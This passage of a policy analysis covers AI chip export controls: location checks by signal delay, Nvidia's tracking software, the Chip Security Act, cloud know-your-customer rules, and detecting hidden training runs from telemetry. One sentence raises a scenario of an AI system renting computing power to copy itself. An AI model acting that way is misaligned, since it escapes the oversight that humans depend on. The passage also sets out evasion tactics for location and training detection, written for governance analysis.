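Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS accredit private auditors to do more of this work, though no accreditation system exists yet. Nvidia also reportedly sent field inspectors to customers in Asia, telephoned others to check that their businesses were genuine, and then cut its list of authorised buyers there (Morales 2026, *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*).

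An auditor can also inspect by video, telling the owner's staff which rack to open and asking them to hold up a code to prove that the feed is live. This avoids a trip, but the owner might substitute AI-generated video.

A more unusual idea is for BIS to recall chips at random by serial number. The owner would have to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours, which leaves little time to fetch them from another country. Avellar and Grunewald expect the burden to be small because data centres replace broken chips anyway. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, about 0.45% needed replacing each year.

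That holds only for small recalls. At the same rate, a site with 16,000 chips replaces about 72 a year, so recalling 300 would seriously disrupt it. Recalling 20 would not, and it would have an 88% chance of catching an owner who had diverted a tenth of the chips, or an 18% chance if the owner had diverted only 1%.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

Between visits, the chips themselves could show where they are. An internet address is poor evidence of location, because whoever runs the network can disguise it. A delay-based check relies on the speed of light instead:

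1. A *landmark*, a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a *challenge*, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark checks that the signature came from that chip's key and measures how long the reply took.

The time sets an upper limit on the distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

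The division by two is there because the signal travels out and back. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply after 10 milliseconds (ms) gives:

200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

If the landmark is in Singapore, this reply rules out mainland China and Hainan, whose nearest point is almost 2,000 km away. It doesn't show whether the chip is in Singapore, Malaysia or western Indonesia, because the circle includes territory in all three. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains how measurements from several landmarks can narrow the area, since the chip must be within the circle around each one.

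Near a border, the nearest landmark has to be very close to the chip. Hanoi is roughly 130 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 1.3 ms to show that a chip was not across the border. The time the chip takes to sign counts towards this limit, and each millisecond adds 100 km to the calculated distance.

A dishonest owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply or sending it by a longer route, but can't make it seem closer, because no signal travels faster than light and the chip can't sign a number before receiving it. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) therefore calls round-trip time one-sided evidence. A quick reply proves that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one could come from Shenzhen or from a nearby building with a bad connection. A rule based on delay must then require the owner to prove that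 the chip is somewhere permitted, and treat a slow reply as a failure to do so.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could also shorten delays with fast private lines. Ordinary internet traffic takes winding routes, so a 10 ms reply often comes from much less than 1,000 km away, the physical limit for fibre. If an official assumes from typical traffic that 10 ms means 500 km, a smuggler with a direct line could be 1,000 km away and appear to be within 500 km. Officials can avoid this mistake by using the physical limit, but this makes the circles larger. To allow for radio links, which are faster than fibre, they would have to assume 300 km per millisecond, which would expand the 10 ms circle to 1,500 km.

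### What the method assumes

The method assumes that the secret key never leaves the chip. A smuggler in Shenzhen could have a computer in Singapore forward each challenge to the chip, but the extra distance would lengthen the delay. If the smuggler copied the key, the computer in Singapore could sign each challenge itself, and the chip would appear to be in Singapore.

Each chip has its own key, so copying the keys from thousands of chips would be expensive if a smuggler had to open each one. A software flaw that exposed many keys at once would be much more serious. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding tamper-resistant security hardware to AI chips and argues that stronger physical protection for the key would make location checks much more trustworthy. The landmarks need protection too, because someone who controlled one could report false times.

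Another approach identifies the chip without a key. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* combines delay with a fingerprint, a pattern of small physical differences between individual chips. In tests, the method located a B200, a recent Nvidia chip, to within 79 km where landmarks were plentiful, and an older V100 to within 298 km where no honest landmark was close by. The paper acknowledges that the guarantees are weaker than with a key, but the method works on rented chips whose built-in identity check the customer cannot use.

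Delay-based checks also need the chip to be running and connected. A chip in a crate can't respond, so these checks can't track a shipment that goes astray on the way to the data centre. A smuggler also wouldn't let a diverted chip respond from China. In practice, the sign of trouble is usually that a chip stops responding, but honest owners' chips also stop responding when they break, lose power or go into storage. At the supercomputing centre's replacement rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips would lose about 450 a year to ordinary faults. An official would need to look for larger or more sudden losses than that.

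### Nvidia's location software

Avellar and Grunewald report that researchers have already built a rudimentary delay-based check for Nvidia's H100. They cite an estimate of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run a network of landmarks. Even $12.5 million is less than the price of 400 chips at $40,000 each. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (June 2025) rated the technique as highly feasible within two to four years, though fairly imprecise.

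In December 2025, Nvidia announced software that customers can install to monitor their chips, including where they are, and denied that it contained a way to switch them off, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025). The software estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. It became generally available for free in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

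On 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia said the software covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that customers could use it to verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits.

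That is a small part of what Nvidia has sold. Even if every chip it shipped in the last quarter of 2025 had counted as two and a half H100s, it would still have shipped nearly 1.2 million chips that quarter. The requirement should raise coverage, but whether it applies depends on the type of customer. It would probably have covered Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, but it would not have covered the supposed property company in Florida, which was neither foreign nor a cloud company.

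The customer also installs the software, and an owner planning to divert chips has a strong reason to disconnect them first. Unlike a sales record, the readings would then show that the chips were gone, but they would not show where the chips went. Nvidia told Reuters that the tool could indicate which country chips were in but declined to elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

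### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would legally require such checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to reliably show, as far as is practicable with existing techniques, whether someone had diverted a chip to a forbidden destination.

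The bill would let the Commerce Department choose the method, which could be signal delay or periodic audits at the buyer's site. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" need not mean random or unannounced, and that an owner who expects an inspector can move equipment beforehand. She says she has no legal expertise, but the Super Micro allegations support her point. She also considers the one-year deadline too long, though the department could act sooner.

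The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, said that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm Foster's account. Two weeks later, though, Nvidia was requiring some of its customers to use location software, so it is hard to argue that tracking is infeasible for its current chips.

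Congressional leaders plan to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, along with the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment and the AI Overwatch Act. Negotiators have softened the MATCH Act's servicing rules so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of facing a complete ban. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

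On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed the three measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal says Scott's approval was the last the leaders needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures had a good chance of becoming law, but they were not yet law in early December.

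### Reporting a location and disabling a chip

Much of the public argument about location checks is really about *kill switches*, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. In a control structure, a location report is feedback, while a kill switch is an actuator.

A false alarm from a location check does more harm if it triggers a kill switch than if it only alerts the seller. If the check is wrong about one chip in a thousand, a company that has sold a million chips has to make 1,000 calls to follow up false alarms. If a kill switch acts on the same readings, 1,000 chips stop working, perhaps including some in a hospital or in the middle of a long training run. A hacker who took over the kill switch could disable many more.

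Nvidia made this case in an August 2025 blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber. Reber argued that a kill switch or a *back door*, a hidden way past a device's security, would be a permanent weakness that criminals or hostile governments would try to exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found security flaws. He rejected the comparison with phones that their owners can locate or wipe remotely, because those features are optional and the owner controls them.

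Chinese regulators had raised the same danger. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip, made for the Chinese market, had back doors, citing American proposals for tracking chips. Its suspicion had some basis, since Reuters had reported in May that Foster wanted to prevent chips from starting up without a proper licence. A year later the Chinese government denounced the plan to put the three chip measures in the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

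Proponents of location checks reply that a check requires no power over the chip. Avellar and Grunewald's version uses the identity key that advanced chips already contain, and an ordinary inspection could satisfy the Chip Security Act's central requirement, which is to detect diversion. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* adds that the check can protect privacy. The chip could measure its distance from a landmark without identifying itself, and certify only that it was in a permitted area.

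They are right on this narrow question, and Reber's arguments against kill switches mostly don't apply to a location check that the owner knows about. But a foreign buyer may still worry that a company that can install software on a chip to report its location might later install software to disable the chip. The company's promise not to do so is hard to verify from abroad. Publishing the software's code and letting outsiders test it would reassure buyers more than another denial.

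Smugglers could also evade a kill switch by keeping a chip offline, where no command can reach it. To stop such a chip, the designer would have to make it shut down unless it regularly received new permission to run. Honest customers' chips would then shut down too if the permission failed to arrive, so a fault in one company's server could halt data centres worldwide.

### Who has to act on the signal

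Caro asks who is responsible for knowing where the chips go. Location software makes the chips easier to track, but it doesn't determine who must act on that information. Avellar and Grunewald stress that their methods only detect violations, and that investigation and penalties have to follow.

If 500 of the 16,000 chips in a Malaysian data centre stopped replying on the same day, the cause could be a power cut, a move to another building or a sale to a smuggler. Ordinary breakdowns would account for only one or two a week.

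| Who could act | What they learn | What they can do | What might go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data centre's owner | Its own chips have stopped replying | Explain the silence, or show the chips to an inspector | The owner may be the smuggler |
| Nvidia | The chips no longer reply to its servers | Ask for an explanation and hold the next shipment | Staff may put the silence down to maintenance |
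| BIS | Whatever the owner or Nvidia passes on, or an audit finds | Inspect the site, warn other sellers or restrict the buyer | An audit may come months later |

If 500 chips suddenly stopped responding, Nvidia would probably know before BIS did. It would have to resolve that warning sign before shipping more, so a cautious company might prefer not to collect location readings unless the law required it.

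The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would have required licence holders to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place. But silence alone may not count as credible information, and a duty to report does not oblige BIS to act quickly, which it failed to do with Megaspeed.

A workable rule would say who must act at each stage and by when. Nvidia could have two days to ask the owner for an explanation, and would stop further deliveries if it got none. BIS could then have a week to send an inspector or warn other sellers. Five hundred chips fill only about 63 servers, which a smuggler could fly out of the country in a few days. If the rule allowed months for each step, it would mostly help investigators work out afterwards what had happened.

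## Cloud companies: checking who rents the computing power

A customer who could not lawfully buy a chip can still use it remotely, even if the chip never leaves its licensed data centre. Suppose a Chinese AI developer rents 5,000 H100s in Malaysia. Its engineers in Beijing can send code and training data over the internet, train a model on the chips, and download the finished model. No hardware crosses a border, so customs officers have nothing to stop, and Nvidia's location software would correctly show every chip in Malaysia. An oversight model that tracks only hardware would therefore miss the developer's use of the chips.

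The cloud company is in the best position to notice who is renting computing power. It knows who pays the bill and how many chips the customer uses, and it can end the customer's access at any time. But for years American export law did not make it responsible for doing so. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore rent one legally. Under the four-part test for a controller, the cloud company had feedback and the means to act, but nobody had made it responsible for acting.

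### An idea from banking

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that cloud companies check who rents their computing power, much as banks check their customers to detect money laundering. They wanted the checks to close the gap in export controls and to show the US government who was training the most capable models, including American companies. They also considered the possibility of an AI system trying to rent computing power to copy itself, which would have trouble passing a check that accepts only real legal entities.

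Cloud companies charge by the chip-hour, so they can work out roughly how many FLOP a customer has used without looking at its data. The scheme would use this running total:

1. The government sets a threshold in FLOP, at first around the amount used to train models such as GPT-4, and revises it as training methods improve.
2. The cloud company adds up each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold.
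3. Before a customer reaches the threshold, the company checks its legal identity, its directors and its *beneficial owners*, the people who control it or own at least 25% of it.
4. The company asks what the computing power is for and whether the customer will rent it out to anyone else.
5. It reports customers who match a high-risk profile, for example because nobody can tell where their money comes from.
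6. It cuts off any customer who reaches the threshold without passing the check.

The running total of rented computing power overstates the size of a training run, because developers also rent chips for experiments. Egan and Heim put the total at two to four times the final run. A total of 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP might therefore mean a final run of between 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

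Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers. A cloud company can stop renting chips to a customer in China, whereas chips sold to China can't be taken back. A ban could also take business from American cloud companies and push China to build its own alternatives. They recommended barring only organisations on the Entity List from renting above the threshold without a licence.

Banking also shows how such a scheme can fail. American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Some customers split their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice known as *structuring*.

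### The proposed rule of January 2024

The US Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer (KYC) checks for cloud companies on 29 January 2024. According to Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024), the proposal carried out a January 2021 executive order on malicious cyber activity and part of President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. The law firm Blank Rome divides the proposal into three parts. First, American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers. Second, the department could have restricted access for certain foreign people or countries. Third, the companies would have had to report foreign customers they knew to be training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

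Lawyers and industry groups criticised the proposal as burdensome and too broad. In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, Slack, Duffy and colleagues pointed out that it would cover services such as content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages close to their readers and which few people would use to train a large AI model.

Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that the proposal defined knowledge as broadly as export law does, so a company could not escape the reporting duty by avoiding the facts. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, argued that cloud companies should be able to rely on what customers certified about their own models. That would have cost little and protected customers'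 secrets, but it would also have made the customer the only source of information about itself, as the buyer was in several of the alleged smuggling cases.

The proposal stalled and was still not law in March 2025, the date of the copy summarised in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA archive of AI policies. By then President Trump had revoked Biden's AI order, which was the basis for the reports on training runs. But a March 2026 notice in the Federal Register extended the national emergency behind the 2021 order for another year, so the department could still revive the identity checks.

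### The remote access rule

The remote access rule of 19 November 2026 works differently. BIS did not tell cloud companies to run a KYC programme for all foreign customers. It attached a condition to the chips. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if three things are true:

- They know that the chips are for a data centre that will provide computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
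- The amount exceeds 12,000,000 TPP.
- The computing power is not for a commercial recommender system, such as the software that chooses what to show people in an online shop or on social media.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will consider licence applications case by case. The rule classifies customers by where they are headquartered, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Dubai counts as Chinese. BIS describes the rule as covering overseas data centres, and the licence requirement applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia therefore seems to fall outside it, although the 2024 proposal would have required the cloud company to identify that customer.

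| | Egan and Heim's scheme | The 2024 proposal | The remote access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to check | American providers of computing power | American cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Chip exporters and overseas data centres |
| Which customers matter | Any large customer | Foreign customers | Companies from China, Macau and other embargoed countries |
| Measure of size | Total FLOP | None for identity checks | TPP |
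| Main duty | Verify, keep records and report | Verify identity and report some training runs | Get a licence |

The rule serves only one of Egan and Heim's two purposes. It can keep computing power from a Chinese developer, but it doesn't help the government learn about a dangerous training run at an American or French company.

"Knowledge" has its usual meaning in export law, which includes awareness that something is highly probable. An exporter has to judge this at the time of the transaction. Data centres, like chip exporters, have a duty to investigate who owns or controls their customers. A server maker that never asks a Malaysian cloud company about its customers would have trouble arguing that it did not know.

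The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres count as linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single unit. For example, two sites with 400 H100s each for the same Chinese customer have a combined TPP of about 12.7 million. That exceeds the threshold if the sites are linked, but each site alone is well under it.

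**Later changes of use.** Suppose a data centre in Jakarta buys 2,000 H100s for an Indonesian bank, the bank leaves, and a Chinese developer wants the chips. The data centre now needs a licence, even if the original sale was proper and even if it bought the chips second-hand. Putting the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't remove this requirement, because the usual exemption for products with a small share of American parts does not apply.

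Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions".

BIS exempted recommender systems because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. But a customer can use the same AI chip to run a recommender system and later to train a language model. To tell whether the exemption still applies, the cloud company needs to know what the customer is running, which is the information customers most want to keep private.

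The rule also puts pressure on other governments. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or stricter licensing. In a control structure, this adds a path from BIS to the data centre through the host government, such as Indonesia's or Malaysia's, which matters because BIS has no police powers there.

### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold equals:

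12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

These would fill about 95 servers. If they run at 40% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, they perform:

758 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second

Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so in that time they complete about 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Larger jobs take much longer:

| Size of training run | Time at the threshold |
|---|---|
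| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 39 days |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 386 days |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 10.6 years |

These figures assume that the customer uses the whole allowance for one run and that the chips never stop. The times would be longer if either assumption were false. But a developer who trains with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve them, because an H100 performs twice as many operations per second in that format. Newer chips make little difference, because a chip with twice the TPP does twice the work, but the customer can rent only half as many before reaching the threshold.

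At a single data centre, the threshold would stop a Chinese company from completing a 10<sup>26</sup> run in any useful time without a licence, but a customer willing to wait could still complete a 10<sup>25</sup> run.

TPP measures capacity regardless of time, so a cloud company can easily apply the threshold by counting the chips before the rental begins. But the threshold can give odd results. A customer who rents 10,000 H100s for a single day is far above it and completes about 3.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, while one who rents 758 for 90 days completes nearly seven times as much. Egan and Heim's running total would rank the two correctly, but a cloud company often can't tell in advance how large the total will be.

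### How a cloud company's check can fail

The cloud company's control action is to grant or refuse access, and it can go wrong in several ways.

| Unsafe control action | Example | What the company doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| It accepts a front company | A firm in Singapore rents 2,000 H100s and passes them on to a Chinese developer | Who uses the chips |
| It refuses a lawful customer | A medical start-up loses its servers because a Chinese fund owns 3% of it | Whether the fund has any control |
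| It checks once and never again | An Indonesian games studio passes in January, and a Chinese company buys it in June | That the owner has changed |
| It misses a customer spread over several providers | A developer rents 750 H100s from each of four cloud companies | How much the customer rents in total |

A front company is hard to detect because its documents may be genuine. A firm in Singapore, for example, may exist, pay its bills and have a local director. If the check only looks for owners with at least 25%, it will miss five nominees with 20% each, and the cloud company will have to decide who really controls the firm. The cloud company's own records may be more useful than the firm's documents. Egan and Heim suggest looking at where the customer's connections come from and whether large amounts of data flow to a country of concern. A smuggler can disguise an internet address but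 would find it harder to explain why a small property company needs 2,000 AI chips.

An analysis of customer checks should count a lawful customer's loss of computing power as a loss, because the rule gives cloud companies an incentive to be too strict. A company that accepts a front risks its supply of chips, while one that refuses an honest customer loses only that customer's business. Even an accurate check would flag many honest customers. Suppose a cloud company has 1,000 large customers, of which 10 are fronts, and its check catches nine fronts in ten but also flags 2% of the others:

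- Fronts flagged: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- Honest customers flagged: 990 × 0.02 ≈ 20

More than two thirds of the flagged customers are honest, so a flag should lead to more questions and not straight to a refusal.

After the takeover, the games studio's new owner could use 5,000 rented H100s to finish a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about 59 days, so a check every three months might come too late. Cloud companies could instead check again after certain events, such as a change of owner, a much larger order, or a pattern of use that doesn't fit the stated purpose.

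A developer that rents 750 H100s from each of four providers stays just under the threshold at each one, so no single provider can detect it. The four rentals total 3,000 H100s, enough to complete 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about 98 days at 40% of peak speed. Developers prefer one large cluster with fast connections between the chips, but even if slow connections halved the speed, the run would take only about six and a half months.

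Cloud companies could find such customers by comparing lists, but American antitrust law may restrict what competitors tell each other. Egan and Heim note that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have allowed companies to share information about cyber threats, and they suggest similar guidance on sharing information about cloud customers. They also mention *private set intersection*, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. It works only if the developer gives both companies the same name, so a developer that used different front companies would escape detection unless the cloud companies also compared beneficial owners.

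BIS would not see the total either. A cloud company has no reason to apply for a licence for a customer below the threshold, so none of the four would tell BIS about the developer.

### Cost and enforcement

*US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (The Nation Thailand, 2026) cites an unnamed source in the Thai technology industry who expects data centres to spend more on verification systems and on staff who understand foreign regulations. Data centres would have to find out who owns each customer, who ultimately uses the chips and whether the customer gives others access. The source also expects some operators to have idle chips if they lose Chinese customers, and says projects that depend on these customers may be delayed.

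Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the total cost of these checks. For comparison, Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, but banks check millions of ordinary people, and far fewer customers rent hundreds of AI chips. Most of those customers already negotiate with a sales team, which will want to know who they are to be sure of getting paid.

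The government also needs money for enforcement. Egan and Heim report that the 2024 federal budget allocated $229 million to FinCEN, the Treasury agency that enforces the banking rules, compared with $191 million to BIS for all its export controls. BIS is now also responsible for a 132-page rule, which Johnson reports the government issued without first asking for public comment. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres.

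BIS's strongest measure against a foreign cloud company is to deny it new chips. That should work well against a company that plans to expand, but less well against one that already has all the chips it needs and doesn't mind if they become outdated. BIS also has to find out that a company is breaking the rule. An honest operator will disclose its Chinese customers when it applies for a licence, but a dishonest or careless one will decide that it has no such customers and not apply.

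The rule's treatment of past rentals could make this worse. Morrison Foerster says that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. Operators can reply that BIS said in 2009 and 2014 that its rules did not cover cloud computing, and a court may have to settle the argument. Meanwhile, an operator with an existing Chinese customer has to decide whether to apply by 17 February. If it fears that BIS will treat the application as an admission of wrongdoing, it may prefer to end the service quietly or hide it. BIS could get better information by promising not to punish past rentals that operators disclose before the deadline.

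### Privacy, competition and the size of the customer

Opponents of customer checks worry that cloud companies will become informers. Newspapers, hospitals and the cloud companies' own competitors all keep secrets on rented servers. Egan and Heim recognise that industry would react strongly to requirements that seriously affected privacy. Some cloud companies already sell *confidential computing*, which technically prevents the company from looking at a customer's data.

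Defenders of these checks usually answer that they affect only very large customers and use information the cloud company already has. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, renting 758 H100s for a year costs about $20 million. A customer who spends that much is almost certainly an organisation, and its bank will already have asked who owns it. Egan and Heim expect most customers to be far below or far above a threshold for frontier models, so a check would rarely affect a customer near the threshold.

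This answer works well for their scheme but would not have worked for the 2024 proposal, which required identity checks on foreign customers of any size.

Whether the remote access rule affects only very large customers depends on how BIS adds up the chips. BIS's summary refers to computing power for "companies" from embargoed countries, while its explanation refers to "an entity". If each customer counts separately, a data centre can ignore the small ones. If they all count together, 95 Chinese customers with one eight-chip server each would put the data centre over the threshold, and it would have to know where even its single-server customers have their headquarters. BIS could remove the doubt by stating that the threshold applies to each customer together with its affiliates.

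Privacy is also a stronger objection to checks on use than to checks on identity. A company's owners, its bill and the number of chips it rents reveal little about its work. But to confirm that a customer runs only a recommender system, the cloud company may have to look more closely at that work. Egan and Heim suggest checking less intrusive signs, such as how the chips connect to one another and how long they run. These can be evidence that a customer is training a model when it claims to be doing something else, but they may not distinguish a recommender system from a language model of the same size.

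Competition is a harder problem because checking costs small cloud companies more per customer. Amazon can spread the cost of a compliance department over a huge number of customers, while a new Thai cloud company may have only a dozen. American cloud companies also benefit from their exemption from the new licence requirement for chips in Thailand and four other countries. According to The Nation Thailand, analysts believe that some business customers may move to Amazon, Microsoft and Google to be surer of getting the latest chips. American officials may not mind this, but it gives other governments a reason to see the rule as industrial policy and to help less with enforcement.

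Chinese customers may also move to cloud companies that use Chinese chips, where no American check applies. Egan and Heim gave this as a reason not to ban these customers. The remote access rule covers far more companies than the Entity List approach they preferred, but it requires a licence rather than a ban. If BIS approves ordinary commercial customers quickly, most of them will have little reason to leave, and BIS will learn who they are and how much computing power they use. If it refuses nearly everyone or takes a year to answer, the customers will go elsewhere and BIS will lose that information.

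## Training runs that no outside party monitors

A cloud company can know who owns and runs a customer and how it pays without knowing anything about the model the customer is training. Suppose an American start-up with well-known investors rents 40,000 H100s in Texas for 90 days. It would pass any KYC check, and the remote access rule, with its threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, applies only to companies from China and other embargoed countries. If the finished model can help people break into hospital networks, people outside the start-up may not find out until one of them tries it.

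### The hazard

The loss to prevent is again L-1, in which an advanced AI system causes deaths or damages national security.

- Hazard H-2: A developer carries out a training run large enough to need safety measures, and nobody outside the developer knows about it [L-1].
- Safety constraint SC-3: Someone outside the developer must know about every such run before it ends [H-2].
- Safety constraint SC-4: If a run does go unnoticed, the authorities must find out before the developer puts the model to use [H-2].

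H-2 can occur without anyone breaking a law, and most unmonitored runs would probably do no harm. The developer might test its model carefully and find nothing wrong. In the worst case, though, the developer overlooks or conceals a dangerous ability, and nobody else can notice. A regulator that doesn't know about the run can't ask for tests or better security.

An analyst could find part of this hazard with a model that includes only developers and a regulator. Such a model already has an arrow for the developer's reports, and an analyst using STPA would ask what happens if a report is missing or false. But the model has no second source of information, and it leaves out developers the regulator doesn't know about. The cloud company can be the second source because it has to know how many chips each customer uses in order to bill them.

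### What a cloud company can see

Heim and colleagues worked out what cloud companies know about their customers' work from privacy policies and interviews with six providers.

| Information | Examples | Does the cloud company have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, and customers can hardly falsify them |
| Readings from the whole cluster | Power use, data traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance |
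| Readings from each server | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some companies collect them |
| The work itself | Code, training data, model settings | No, and most systems keep staff from looking |

The first three kinds of information can often distinguish training from *inference*, which is running a finished model for users. In a large training run, thousands of chips work together on one model. Each chip processes some data, calculates how the model should change, and exchanges results with other chips before the next step. The servers therefore send one another a lot of data in a regular pattern but exchange little with the internet. A cluster that serves users has constant outside traffic, and its load depends on how many requests arrive.

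Power use differs too. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) notes that training typically keeps thousands of chips at or near their rated power for days or months. The load looks steady from hour to hour, but a meter that takes several readings a second shows it rising and falling about once a second, because the chips draw more power while they calculate than while they exchange results.

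The cloud company may be able to make a first guess about a customer's plans from the order alone. A customer who asks for tens of thousands of AI chips on a very fast network probably wants to train a large model.

### How well classification works

Heim and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which software identified AI workloads of ten types with 95% accuracy. They doubt it would do as well in a commercial data centre, because researchers in this field mostly ran the test jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. They add that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

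Researchers have since tried taking readings at different distances from the chip. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used counters that Nvidia builds into its chips, which record metrics such as temperature, power and memory use but nothing about the data. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around a chip's power cables. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on the power supply to a whole data centre.

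| Study | Readings | Test | Result without disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip counters, once a second | 1,404 runs on nine kinds of Nvidia chip | 98.2% accuracy at telling training from other work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power probe, 10 million times a second | 930 five-second recordings from one H200 | 97% accuracy at separating training, inference and non-AI work |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Building's power meter, at least twice a second | Simulated data centres | At least 96% of training runs detected, with 1% false alarms |

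None of the three tested a real frontier run. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at a time, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one.

Kimpson and colleagues' 1% false-alarm rate applies to each five-minute recording. A day has 288 of those, so a data centre that trained nothing would set off about three alarms a day. Combining a whole day's recordings lowers the rate to 0.1% per run. The detector also responds to a regular cycle, whatever its cause, so other work with a similar rhythm can trigger it.

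Detection is less accurate when someone tries to disguise the training. Rahman and Tajdari's software did much worse on the hardest disguised jobs. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, the best disguise went undetected through a full day of monitoring in up to 13% of runs. In small-scale training, however, the operator needed 93% to 267% more computing power to get an equally good model with that disguise. If that held for large runs, hiding the equivalent of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take between 1.9 and 3.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the extra chips would appear on the bill.

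### Estimating the size of a run

Once a cloud company suspects that a customer is training a model, it can estimate the size of the run:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. If the Texas start-up gets 34%, its 90 days (7.8 million seconds) come to:

40,000 × 989 trillion × 0.34 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.05 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

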